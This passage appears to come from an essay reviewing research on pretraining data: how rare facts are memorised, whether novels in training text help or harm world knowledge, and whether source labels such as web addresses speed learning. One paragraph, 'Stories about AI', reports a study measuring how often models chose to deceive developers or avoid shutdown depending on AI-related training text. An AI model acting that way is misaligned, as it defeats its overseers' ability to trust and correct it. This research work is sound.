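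Each model had a sharp threshold for the share of biographies in its training data, below which it learned almost none of them. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up 25% of the tokens or less, and improved steadily only once the share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of the tokens and was 80% accurate at 40%. Longer training had reversed much of the loss caused by random filler, but it didn't help below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

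Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose the lowest loss a model can reach on web text is *C* + *A*·*M*^(−α), where *M* is the capacity it uses for that text. One more unit of capacity then lowers the loss by about α*A*·*M*^(−α−1). If the model uses that unit for a biography instead, the benefit depends on how often the biography appears. A fact is therefore worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1).

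The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer, so scale helps a great deal here. The web text also takes up capacity because it contains so many patterns worth learning, not because it is worthless, as "junk" suggests.

By the same account, making each fact appear more often should help a model learn it. Gu and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was 10% Wikipedia biographies. Discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. In another run, they kept all the biographies and added compact restatements of name, birth date and occupation, while holding the total share at 10%. When the restatements were 30% as long as the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many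 facts.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) got a similar result with a Wikipedia corpus in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They used the training loss to choose which text to keep, aiming for fewer facts that appeared at more even frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters then memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with ordinary training. This matched the number memorised by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the whole corpus.

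In both studies the discarded text was informative, and presumably most of it was true. A small model can't store a whole encyclopedia, so even good articles take up capacity it could use for others. Someone who judged the documents one at a time would have no reason to remove any of them.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy how large the "optimal core of intelligence" would have to be. Karpathy guessed about a billion parameters, when leading models had about a trillion. He argued that pretraining does two separate things, filling a model with knowledge and building the circuits that let it reason and learn from its context. He wants to keep the circuits, which he calls the cognitive core, and have the model look up most facts.

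Karpathy blamed the web for the size of current models. He said a random document from a pretraining set is "total garbage", such as stock tickers and slop, and developers need huge models to compress it all. He added that "most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work." He proposed using capable models to reduce the training set to its cognitive parts, and probably also training a small model to imitate a larger one. He conceded that a model needs some basic knowledge, because it can't think well if it has to look everything up.

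The capacity experiments support part of this. A model trained on poor text can need many more parameters to store the same useful facts, and better data can let a small model match one ten times its size. But the random filler reduced how many useful facts the models stored without taking up much storage itself, since the models learned almost nothing about the people in it. So a trillion-parameter model isn't necessarily full of old stock tickers. The experiments also measured only stored facts, most of which Karpathy would remove anyway, so a twentyfold loss of facts doesn't imply that a core could be 20 times smaller.

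We can estimate from these figures how much such a core would have to look up. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters could hold 2 billion bits, about a seventh of the 14 billion that Allen-Zhu and Li give as an upper estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. Storing that much would leave no room for the circuits.

Evidence from real models also suggests that facts and reasoning scale differently. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as when a little-known journal began. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter on reasoning benchmarks doubles about every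 three and a half months.

This fits Karpathy's view that developers can shrink the part of a model used for thinking, but that facts still take up space. If training sets improved over the period, it gives less support to the idea that cleaner text frees a lot of room for facts. The evidence is indirect, though. Developers may have filtered out the pages that contained these obscure facts, and some models may have refused questions they could have answered correctly.

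Allen-Zhu's experiments bear more directly on reasoning. In one test, a prompt gives three people's birth years, states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The model must answer without writing out any steps. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, found that no model with up to 8 billion parameters reliably beat guessing after pretraining on a trillion tokens of filtered, partly rewritten web text. In Part 4.1, a 12-layer transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2 learned to follow chains of four links because its training data contained many such chains. For this narrow skill, suitable data mattered more than size. But the gain came from adding examples of the skill, and the web text used in Part 4.2 was already fairly clean.

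In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the idea of a cognitive core and predicted that knowledge would prove integral to thinking. He wrote that someone equally clever who knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb", and that a billion parameters would not be enough. He also doubted that memorising garbage does any harm. Developers could easily filter out stock tickers, so he suspected that such text was useful in some way.

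Allen-Zhu and Li showed that uninformative text reduces the knowledge a model stores, at least when that text never repeats and looks just like the useful text. Mowshowitz's main objection is still unanswered, because none of these experiments removed knowledge from a model and then measured its reasoning. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they trained models to calculate slopes, which gives some support to the idea that reasoning depends on memorised material.

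### Novels as filler

Fiction differs from the random biographies in several ways, most of which make it look less harmful. One is that it makes up a much smaller share of the text. If novels were 5% of a corpus, replacing them with more of everything else would make each remaining fact about 5% more frequent. That would help only with facts that already appeared almost often enough to be learned. By contrast, the compact restatements that produced Gu and colleagues' twentyfold gain roughly tripled the frequency of each fact.

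Facts about famous novels also take up little of a model's capacity. If a model learned 1,000 facts about each of 1,000 well-known books, at 10 bits per fact, it would store 10 million bits, or 1% of what a billion-parameter model can hold after seeing each fact 100 times in training. Reviews, summaries and school essays repeat many of these facts, and users ask about them, so it would be odd to count them as uninformative.

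Obscure novels and fan fiction are more like the random filler. The name of an innkeeper in a little-read fantasy novel may appear in no other document. But after the first mention, the model can copy the name from the context, so later mentions produce little loss. Most of the other sentences describe doors, weather and arguments much as thousands of other books do, so the model can reuse what it learns across books.

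A model probably wouldn't remember the innkeeper for long. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented subjects, including a government of Mars, into the pretraining data of the open model OLMo. Each appearance made the right completions more probable, but the effect then faded, though more slowly when later appearances used new wording. Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are too far apart. Obscure novels could still do harm, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models also failed to learn the filler people, yet the filler damaged the models' other knowledge.

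Style may offer better protection, because a novel rarely looks like a reference work, whereas the random biographies looked exactly like the useful ones. Allen-Zhu and Li report that marking the filler with its own token works as well as marking the useful text. If a model can recognise a novel from its style, the style may serve the same purpose as the token, and the worst-case loss may be closer to twofold than twentyfold.

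Their experiment included no novels, but it would be easy to adapt. A researcher could keep the useful biographies at 100 exposures and fill the other seven eighths of the corpus with little-known novels in one run and ordinary web pages in another. The comparison should cover several model sizes, since Gu and colleagues' thresholds suggest that the same filler text could leave a small model with almost none of the biographies while barely reducing what a larger model stores.

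## Adding fiction to training data and removing it

To test how novels affect a model, or to remove them, developers first have to find them in the training data. This is fairly easy with whole books. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, and in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) used that collection to measure how copyrighted text affects language models. Many of the books had no genre label, so the team trained a classifier that distinguished fiction from nonfiction by its wording with 98% accuracy.

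Web pages are harder, because they are shorter and few of them are fiction. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. They used Llama 3.1 405B to label sample pages, then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate it. One of the formats, Creative Writing, covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. On pages where Llama was confident of the format, the classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. Without the page's web address, average agreement fell to 88.9%. These figures measure agreement with Llama, which also makes mistakes.

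Because fiction is rare on the web, much of what even an accurate classifier flags as fiction can be something else. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the fiction and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Among 1,000 pages, 19 of them fiction, it would flag about 17 pages of fiction and 10 other pages, so more than a third of the pages a developer deleted would not be fiction. In a library where a quarter of the books are novels, only about 3% of the books the same classifier flagged would be nonfiction.

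### Hard cases and known shares

Wettig and colleagues' scheme has no format for satire, role-play or plot summaries. Going by its definitions, a satirical report would probably count as a news article, and a role-playing game in forum posts as a comment section. Film transcripts share a format with transcripts of court hearings. The Literature topic doesn't help identify fiction either, since it covers criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while a book excerpt about a first date belongs under Social Life.

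A developer may want to treat plot summaries and satire differently. A plot summary isn't fiction as defined here, because its author correctly asserts that the events happen in a novel. It may also be a model's best evidence that the novel's world is invented, so deleting it along with the novel could make the model more likely to mistake that world for the real one. Satire is more worrying because it imitates the style of real reports, so a classifier that relies on style will tend to miss the invented text most likely to mislead a model.

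The share of fiction varies enormously between corpora:

| Corpus | Share that is fiction | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| First GPT model (2018) | Nearly all | A collection of about 7,000 novels |
| Norwegian publishers' books | 29% | Words |
| Original BERT | About 25% | Words |
| Full Norwegian corpus, with web text and newspapers | At least 6% | Words |
| Cleaned web crawl | 1.9% | Tokens of creative writing, including poems and lyrics |

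The top row comes from Roland and So, who recount that OpenAI trained its first GPT only on novels, and that the model still did slightly better than earlier systems on standard language tests. Pretraining on fiction can evidently give a model a good grasp of English, but those tests don't measure what it learned about the world.

### Sorted web text

Wettig and colleagues also trained 512 small models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for two benchmarks. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The predicted mixtures cut Creative Writing from 1.9% of tokens to 0.4% for MMLU, 1.0% for HellaSwag, and 0.3% for the two together.

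This doesn't mean that stories did harm, because the number of training tokens was fixed. More of one format meant less of another, and tutorials and academic writing were more useful for these tests. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the mixture of formats predicted to suit both benchmarks, gained 1.8 points on average over nine tests but lost 2.5 points on Social IQa, a test about social situations. The lack of stories probably doesn't explain that loss, because the mixture aimed at MMLU alone had almost as little creative writing, and the model trained on it scored slightly above the baseline on Social IQa. A popular quality filter nearly tripled the share of creative writing and still raised the average score.

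Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, trained separate 1.71-billion-parameter models on different registers, or kinds of writing, using up to 100 billion tokens of web text for each. The model trained on the Narrative register did well on Social IQa and on a test of identifying whom a pronoun refers to, but barely beat guessing on hard science questions. The researchers describe Narrative as news and blogs, and none of the registers they tested was prose fiction, so these results don't show the effect of training on novels, even though they look like what one would expect from it.

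Two of their other results are relevant. A model trained only on news, which is part of the Narrative register, was among the worst on average and clearly worse than the Narrative model. A broad label can therefore hide large differences between the kinds of text under it, and this may also be true of "fiction". The model trained on the unsorted mixture beat every model trained on a single main register, including the one for wikis and information sites, so keeping only the most factual-looking pages would have produced a worse model by these tests.

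### The Norwegian experiment

De la Rosa and colleagues' Mímir project comes closest to testing fiction directly. Norway's Ministry of Culture and Equality wanted the evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The researchers trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words of web text, Wikipedia, code, public documents and out-of-copyright books and newspapers. They then trained nine copies of it for 10,000 more steps, each on a different selection of publishers' books and newspapers. They tested all the models on 28 tasks in Norwegian, grouped the results into nine skills scored from 0 to 100, and added up the nine scores.

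| Text used in the extra steps | Billions of words | Total score | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 414.0 | – |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% |
| All books | 18.1 | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% |
| Books originally in Norwegian | 13.4 | 427.9 | +3.4% |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | 435.6 | +5.2% |
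| Original books and newspapers | 22.4 | 436.8 | +5.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | 441.0 | +6.5% |

In the study's headline figures, adding fiction lowered the score by 1.40%, adding nonfiction raised it by 3.22%, and adding nonfiction with newspapers raised it by 6.52%. De la Rosa and colleagues write that fiction was the only addition that lowered the score, but in the detailed scores in their appendix, the model trained with translated books also scored below the base model.

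The score fell below the base model's when the extra text was all fiction, but the results for mixtures are more relevant to deciding whether to leave novels in a corpus. The model trained on all the books, with fiction making up 29% of the words, scored almost exactly the same as the one trained on nonfiction alone. When the mixture also had newspapers, including the novels lowered the score by 5.3 points, or a little over 1%.

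The total also hides where the points came from:

| Skill | Base | Fiction | Nonfiction | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian grammar and idiom | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
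| Summarising | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

Of the 19-point gap between the nonfiction and fiction models, 11 points come from Norwegian grammar and idiom, a skill whose tests include correct use of commas. Without that skill, the nonfiction model scores 374.9, slightly below the base model's 375.7, and the fiction model scores 367.0. The nonfiction model's advantage over the base model therefore came entirely from better Norwegian, which matters to a Norwegian developer but is little evidence about world models.

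With fiction in the training data, world knowledge fell by 1.4 points and commonsense reasoning rose by 1.5. These are the two skills closest to a world model. The world knowledge tests are a science quiz and a general quiz from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, and the commonsense test asks about everyday situations. This is roughly what one would expect if novels contain few quiz answers but a lot about how people and objects behave. Translated books gave the best commonsense score of all nine copies, 43.3.

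Fiction caused its largest fall, 5.5 points, in the score for fairness and truthfulness, which is based partly on questions about popular misconceptions. A supporter of the argument about web text could cite this result, but newspapers lowered the score by the same amount. Since newspapers present what they print as fact, invented events aren't needed to explain the fall. The score also combines truthfulness with a test of social bias, so it's unclear which of them changed.

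Fiction most clearly improved the variety and readability of generated text, a score that rose by 7.8%. The score is based on repetition, sentence length and the number of long words. It measures style, but it counts as much toward the total as world knowledge does.

### How far to trust the result

Each copy processed about 42 billion tokens in its extra steps, however much text its selection contained. The fiction was less than half as large as the nonfiction, so the copy trained on fiction went through its text about 2.3 times as often as the copy trained on nonfiction. The number of passes that de la Rosa and colleagues give for their larger corpora implies roughly four or five passes through the fiction and about two through the nonfiction.

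Myntti and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which found that up to four passes over the same data do almost no harm. The fiction run was at or just beyond that limit, so repetition may explain part of the result but probably not all of it. The two selections that lowered the total, fiction and translated books, were also the smallest and so the most repeated. But the newspaper collection was smaller than the nonfiction one, and the model trained on it did much better. Many translated books are presumably novels, so it is impossible to tell from these rows whether genre or repetition lowered the total.

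The study reports one run for each selection and no significance tests of the differences. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 questions and disagree on the answers to 200 of them. Even if they are equally good, their scores would typically differ by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, which is the size of the fall in world knowledge. The real tests may be longer or shorter. Randomness in training would add to this variation, and so would the scoring, which took the best result across several prompts and numbers of worked examples.

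The study also lacks a control model trained for 10,000 more steps on the base text. All nine copies did worse than the base model at reading comprehension and summarising, whatever they trained on. This suggests that switching to a narrow selection of text itself weakens some skills, perhaps because the model partly forgets what it learned from the wider mixture. The control would let us separate that loss from the effect of novels. The experiment tests what happens when a model ends its training on novels alone, while the argument about web text concerns novels scattered through the whole of pretraining. The base corpus also contained some fiction already, since it included more than 2 billion words of old books.

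De la Rosa and colleagues trained one model from scratch on everything, including the fiction. It beat the base model by 6.7% overall and by 2.3 points on world knowledge. Its training data also included newspapers, nonfiction and extra web text, so this only shows that a corpus with about 6% modern fiction can produce a better-informed model than a corpus without it. When they started instead from Mistral 7B, which had already trained mostly on English, the advantage of the larger corpus shrank to 0.6%, and world knowledge was 1.8 points lower. They suggest that extra text helps less when a model has already trained on a lot of text, or that Mistral had already trained on similar books. Either way, developers of much larger models should expect smaller effects than those in the tables.

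### BERT, Llama and smaller experiments

In Roland and So's experiment with BERT, described in the first section, novels replaced a quarter of the Wikipedia text from the start of training. The resulting model correctly guessed 66% of hidden words in unseen novels, compared with 54% for the model trained on Wikipedia alone. On hidden words in Wikipedia articles, it scored two percentage points lower.

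The model with novels was better at pronouns than the Wikipedia model, but "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it did worst by comparison. A name in an encyclopedia usually refers to a real person whom other articles may mention too, whereas each Michelle in a novel is somebody new. The model may have learned from novels that a first name tells you little, or it may just have seen fewer articles about real people. A third model trained only on the 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia would distinguish between these explanations.

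Roland and So also had the models generate 50 sentences without a prompt. About half of the sentences from the model trained with novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions, although novels were only a quarter of its training text. The sample is small and BERT is poorly suited to generating text, but the result suggests that a model given no sign of what kind of document it is writing may produce fiction more often than fiction's share of its training text would predict. This would matter for short questions asked without context, though later training as an assistant presumably removes much of the effect.

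The copyright lawsuit Kadrey v. Meta revealed that Meta had run its own experiments with novels. According to the Business Insider article *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), the company replaced part of a Llama model's training data with pirated books and retrained the model. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, improved by 4.5% with science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% with fiction alone. Its score on Social IQa improved by up to 5.5%.

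BoolQ is a poor test of whether novels weaken a model's grasp of facts, even though one would not expect fiction alone to do better than fiction with science books if they did. One of its questions is whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*, so knowledge of fiction directly raises the score. In the standard version, each question also comes with a passage containing the answer, so a gain may reflect better reading rather than more knowledge. Wettig and colleagues dropped BoolQ from their average because it was unreliable in models with 1.4 billion parameters. A model trained on filtered text scored 9.4 points lower on BoolQ than one trained on unfiltered text, despite doing better overall. A 6% change is well within that range, though Meta's models may have been larger and their scores steadier.

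*What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022) compares very small models pretrained on product reviews, pairs of short sentences and simple short stories. The models were tested on tasks that had little to do with the content of the text, such as recognising palindromes and anagrams. Pretraining helped with these corpora too, even though none was chosen to teach the concepts involved. Part of what a model gains from text apparently doesn't depend on what the text is about or whether it is true. This is evidence against treating novels as wasted tokens, but it doesn't show whether they distort what a model learns about facts.

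The choice of test can even reverse a result. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes nine language models trained further on either formal or informal Québec French. Informal text lowered scores on Québec expressions in eight of the nine models, by 4.0% on average, and raised scores on a matching test of standard French expressions in all nine, by 5.0%. Formal text tended to do the opposite. Grammar scores barely moved. The result for Norwegian fiction also depends on the choice of tests, and it comes from a single model.

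### Stories about AI

Fiction may affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed only in their text about AI. They then tested what each model thought an AI assistant would do when a misaligned choice, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, would benefit it. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI, including science fiction about characters such as HAL 9000, reduced this to 31%. Adding about 1% of synthetic documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%, and adding the same amount about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. Some of these documents were science fiction passages and film plots, but others were news articles and research papers, so the effect can't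 be attributed to fiction alone. After identical further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with good examples, but the model with bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. *Story Imprinting* (2026) isolates the effect of fiction better. It fine-tuned a model on 6,000 stories about human characters, and the resulting assistant picked up habits from the characters whose disposition resembled its own. The AI company Anthropic also reports that stories about AIs behaving admirably improve its models' alignment. These results concern behavior rather than knowledge, but they give developers a reason to select stories individually rather than remove all fiction.

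### A decisive ablation

A better experiment would train four kinds of model on the same factual text, say 26 billion tokens. One kind would get only that text, and the other three would each get 3 billion extra tokens of either novels, nonfiction books or more factual web pages. The researchers would spread the extra text evenly through training and use no document more than once. A cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens holds only about 3.8 billion tokens of creative writing, including poems, so most of the novels would have to come from a collection of books.

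The model with no extra text is the most important of the four, because it separates harm from lost opportunity:

| Result for the model with novels | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| More errors about the world than with no extra text | Novels damage what the model learns from factual text |
| About as many errors as with no extra text | Novels are harmless, but the tokens could have been better spent |
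| Fewer errors than with no extra text, but more than with extra factual text | Novels teach something about the world, less efficiently than factual text does |
| As few errors as with extra factual text | Removing novels gains nothing |

Each kind of model would need several runs with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the documents. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between single runs of two kinds of model has a standard error of 1.4 points, as large as the effect of fiction on world knowledge in the Norwegian study. Five runs of each kind reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points, and ten reduce it to about 0.45.

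This would take a modest amount of compute. Wettig and colleagues needed 183 hours on one Nvidia H100, a high-end GPU, to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. Training four kinds of model with five seeds each would take about 3,700 GPU hours, less than a fifth of what Tice and colleagues used for one of their models.

The tests should concentrate on subjects where novels and factual text disagree. One set of questions would cover things fiction tends to misrepresent, such as the effects of a blow to the head or how often resuscitation succeeds. The researchers would compare the probability the model gives each outcome with its real frequency. A second set, equally difficult, would cover things novelists rarely mention, such as tides and melting points. If fiction distorts the world model, errors should grow mainly on the first set and in the direction of the fictional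 convention. If novels merely displace useful text, errors should grow on both sets.

Planting invented claims in the training data would test more directly whether a model keeps fiction separate from fact. The researchers could invent 100 details about real places, such as a bridge in Leeds that doesn't exist, and insert each one into many novels in some training runs and into the same number of nonfiction books in others. No other text would mention the bridge, so a model that described it could only have learned about it from those insertions. A trial run should check that claims planted in nonfiction appear often enough for a model of this size to learn them. The researchers would then ask each model about Leeds in a factual setting. If models trained on the altered novels mention the bridge as often as those trained on the altered nonfiction, they have not kept the fiction separate.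 If they mention it only when asked to continue a story, they have learned it as fiction.

The researchers should fix the questions and the scoring before training starts. They should report each skill separately, because in a single total, predicting commas could again count for more than knowledge. They should also repeat the comparison between novels and extra factual text with a model about five times as large, which would take roughly 9,000 GPU-hours with five seeds each. If the gap narrowed at the larger size, developers of the biggest models would have little to gain from removing novels, though developers of small models might still have good reason to remove them.

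## Labelling text by source and truth

A developer who worries about training on novels can label them as novels instead of deleting them. The model can still learn from them about motives, conversation and grammar, and the label adds only a few tokens to each document. The developer also has to decide what the label describes, where it goes, whether the model must learn to predict it, and how the model should respond when a user's question has no label.

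### What a label can add

A label should help most where the text doesn't show what kind of document it is. There is a limit, however, to how much a label can improve prediction. For an ideal predictor, seeing the label first lowers the total loss on a document, on average, by the information that the label and the document share. This can't exceed the information in the label itself:

saving per document ≤ H(label) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k)

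Here p(k) is the share of documents with label *k*. If one document in twenty is fiction, a two-valued label ("fiction" or "not fiction") can lower an ideal model's loss by at most 0.20 nats per document. In a document of 1,000 tokens that is 0.0002 nats per token, compared with a typical loss of 2 to 3 for a small language model. A real model may miss clues that an ideal one would catch, so the label could lower its loss by more. Even so, a developer who watched only the training loss would probably see no effect from a perfect genre label. If such labels are useful, it is because they matter a great deal at a few points in the text, or because they change how the network organises what it learns.

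Labels in the training text also don't ensure a factual answer to an unlabelled question. In the earlier example of thrillers and concussion, a model can learn from labels that the outcome depends on the kind of document. But if a question has no label or other clue, the best prediction still gives the thriller version a probability of 80%. To benefit fully from labelling, the developer has to supply the factual label when the model answers, or train the model to treat questions as factual.

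### Web addresses as labels

Most web corpora already record the address of each page, which makes it the cheapest label available. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested it with a method they call metadata conditioning then cooldown, or MeCo:

1. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document.
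2. The model reads the domain name but doesn't have to predict it. Only the document's own tokens count toward the loss, because early trials that also counted the label gave slightly worse benchmark scores.
3. For the last 10% of training, the cooldown, they leave the labels out and change nothing else.
4. The finished model works without a label, but a user can still add one to a prompt.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of labelled, filtered web text averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third.

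The gain varied by task. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and by only 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They fell by 1.6 on Social IQa. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once and used at most 1,000 questions per task. Chance alone would typically move each of these differences by about 1.4 points, and the ten-task average by about 0.45, according to the estimate in the previous section. The one-point average gain is therefore probably real, but most of the single-task changes could be due to chance. Better evidence for a real gain is that MeCo also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and models trained on two other corpora.

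The model trained with labels was no better than the ordinary one at predicting unlabelled text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens.

To find out why the method works, Gao and colleagues varied the label and the schedule:

| What stood in front of the documents | Average score |
|---|---|
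| Nothing | 55.7 |
| Domain name throughout, no cooldown | 50.3 |
| Domain name on 90% of the text, unlabelled text mixed in throughout | 56.4 |
| Domain name, then cooldown (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| Full web address, then cooldown | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org", then cooldown | 56.2 |
| A random string for each domain, then cooldown | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by another model, then cooldown | 56.6 |

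A model that had always seen labels did badly without them, so some unlabelled text is essential if users won't supply labels.

The most informative result is that random strings worked as well as the real names, so the model didn't need to recognise "wikipedia" as the name of an encyclopedia. The labels only had to show which documents came from the same place, so developers wouldn't have to rate every site for reliability. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may learn which sites are useful and give them more weight, or it may simply build a more orderly representation of the corpus without distinguishing good text from bad. Only the first explanation helps the case for labelling fiction.

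Topic labels worked about as well as domain names but took far more computation to generate: roughly 1,500 GPU hours, about as much as training the model. Training computation grows with the number of parameters, but labelling the same text takes a fixed amount, so the same labels would add only a little over 2% to the computation needed to train a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Steering with a label

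A model trained with MeCo responds to labels in its prompts. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 1.6-billion-parameter model answered 54.7% of questions correctly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Adding the address of a trivia site, Fact Monster, raised this to 60.9%, and adding that of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. The model's parameters were the same, so the label changed only how it used what it had learned. When a prompt has no label, some of a model's wrong answers may therefore come from imitating the wrong kind of website.

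The addresses don't have to be real. Gao and colleagues invented one to suit each of the ten benchmarks, such as "factquizmaster" for elementary science, which raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2. The same addresses raised the ordinary model's score by only 0.1.

They also had the models write 4,096 passages from scratch and scored them with a classifier for toxic comments. Starting with the label en.wikipedia.org made toxic output several times less likely than with the ordinary model and no label. This result is about tone. The team did not check whether the passages became more accurate, and a polite passage can still be false.

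### Which labels speed up learning

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several labels and got a less encouraging result. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They labelled nine in ten documents and spread the unlabelled ones through training. The labels were the full web address, an educational-value score rounded to a whole number, and a topic and format from the 24-by-24 scheme described in the previous section.

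Only the web address helped. When the prompt contained five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 for the ordinary model, and it needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. Without worked examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Fan and colleagues think the model needs a longer prompt to identify the kind of text, as earlier experiments with artificial grammars also suggested. If so, labels may help little with short factual questions, which give few clues.

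The format labels are the closest of these to a genre label, because one of the 24 formats is Creative Writing. They brought no gain, but this is a weak test of labelling fiction, because the corpus contained only pages that a classifier had rated as educational and so presumably held few stories.

Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce MeCo and found no improvement. They suggest that differences in the data, models and test software could explain this. In their runs, mixing in unlabelled text throughout training worked better than saving it for the end, whereas Gao and colleagues had found saving it slightly better. Because the results conflict, a developer would need to test either schedule before relying on it.

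A follow-up showed that the earlier conclusion about web addresses had been too broad. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used the same set-up with more detailed labels, and also tried putting each label at the end of the text:

| Label | Average with label before the text | Average with label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
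| Educational value, in whole numbers | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Educational value, in tenths | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, from fixed lists | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | not tested |

The two studies' results agree for every label they share. The corpus included only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 for educational value, so the score rounded to a whole number had three possible values and gave the model very little information. Scoring in tenths gives about 30 values. With this finer score placed before the text, a model matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens, the same saving as with web addresses. Fan and colleagues conclude that labels need to be fine-grained. The success of the model-written topics in the MeCo experiments also fits this conclusion.

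The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, though. The fixed lists allow 576 combinations of topic and format, far more than the 30 or so quality scores, but they didn't help at all. The number of categories also doesn't easily explain why the blank tokens, which carried no information about the document, produced about 40% of the gain from web addresses. The model attended less to one of these tokens when processing high-quality text, so it may have used them to keep track of its own estimate of quality. Part of the benefit of labels may come from giving the model a place to store such an estimate.

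A label placed after the text can't affect how these models read it, because they read from left to right. Instead, the model has to predict the label, which rewards it for working out what kind of text it has just read. This approach suits a developer whose users won't supply labels. The finer quality scores did not help in this position, perhaps because the model became too specialised in scoring. Fan and colleagues' probes for topic were less accurate on the model that predicted these finer scores than on the one that predicted whole-number scores.

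Using more labels did not produce better models. Adding the finer quality score to the web address sped up early learning, but the final model was about as good as one trained with no labels. In the first study, combining the address with the coarse score gave a worse average than using neither.

The addresses also show why training loss is a poor guide to benchmark performance. They were the only label that clearly lowered the loss, which Fan and colleagues attribute largely to copying, since the end of an address often summarises the page. Yet the end of the address alone raised the average benchmark score only to 46.9, while the domain name alone raised it to 47.2.

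All of these differences are about a point or less. The follow-up averages three runs for the labels that beat ordinary training, but apparently reports only one run of ordinary training. A second baseline, with empty label markers, also scored 46.7, which makes it less likely that the ordinary run was unlucky.

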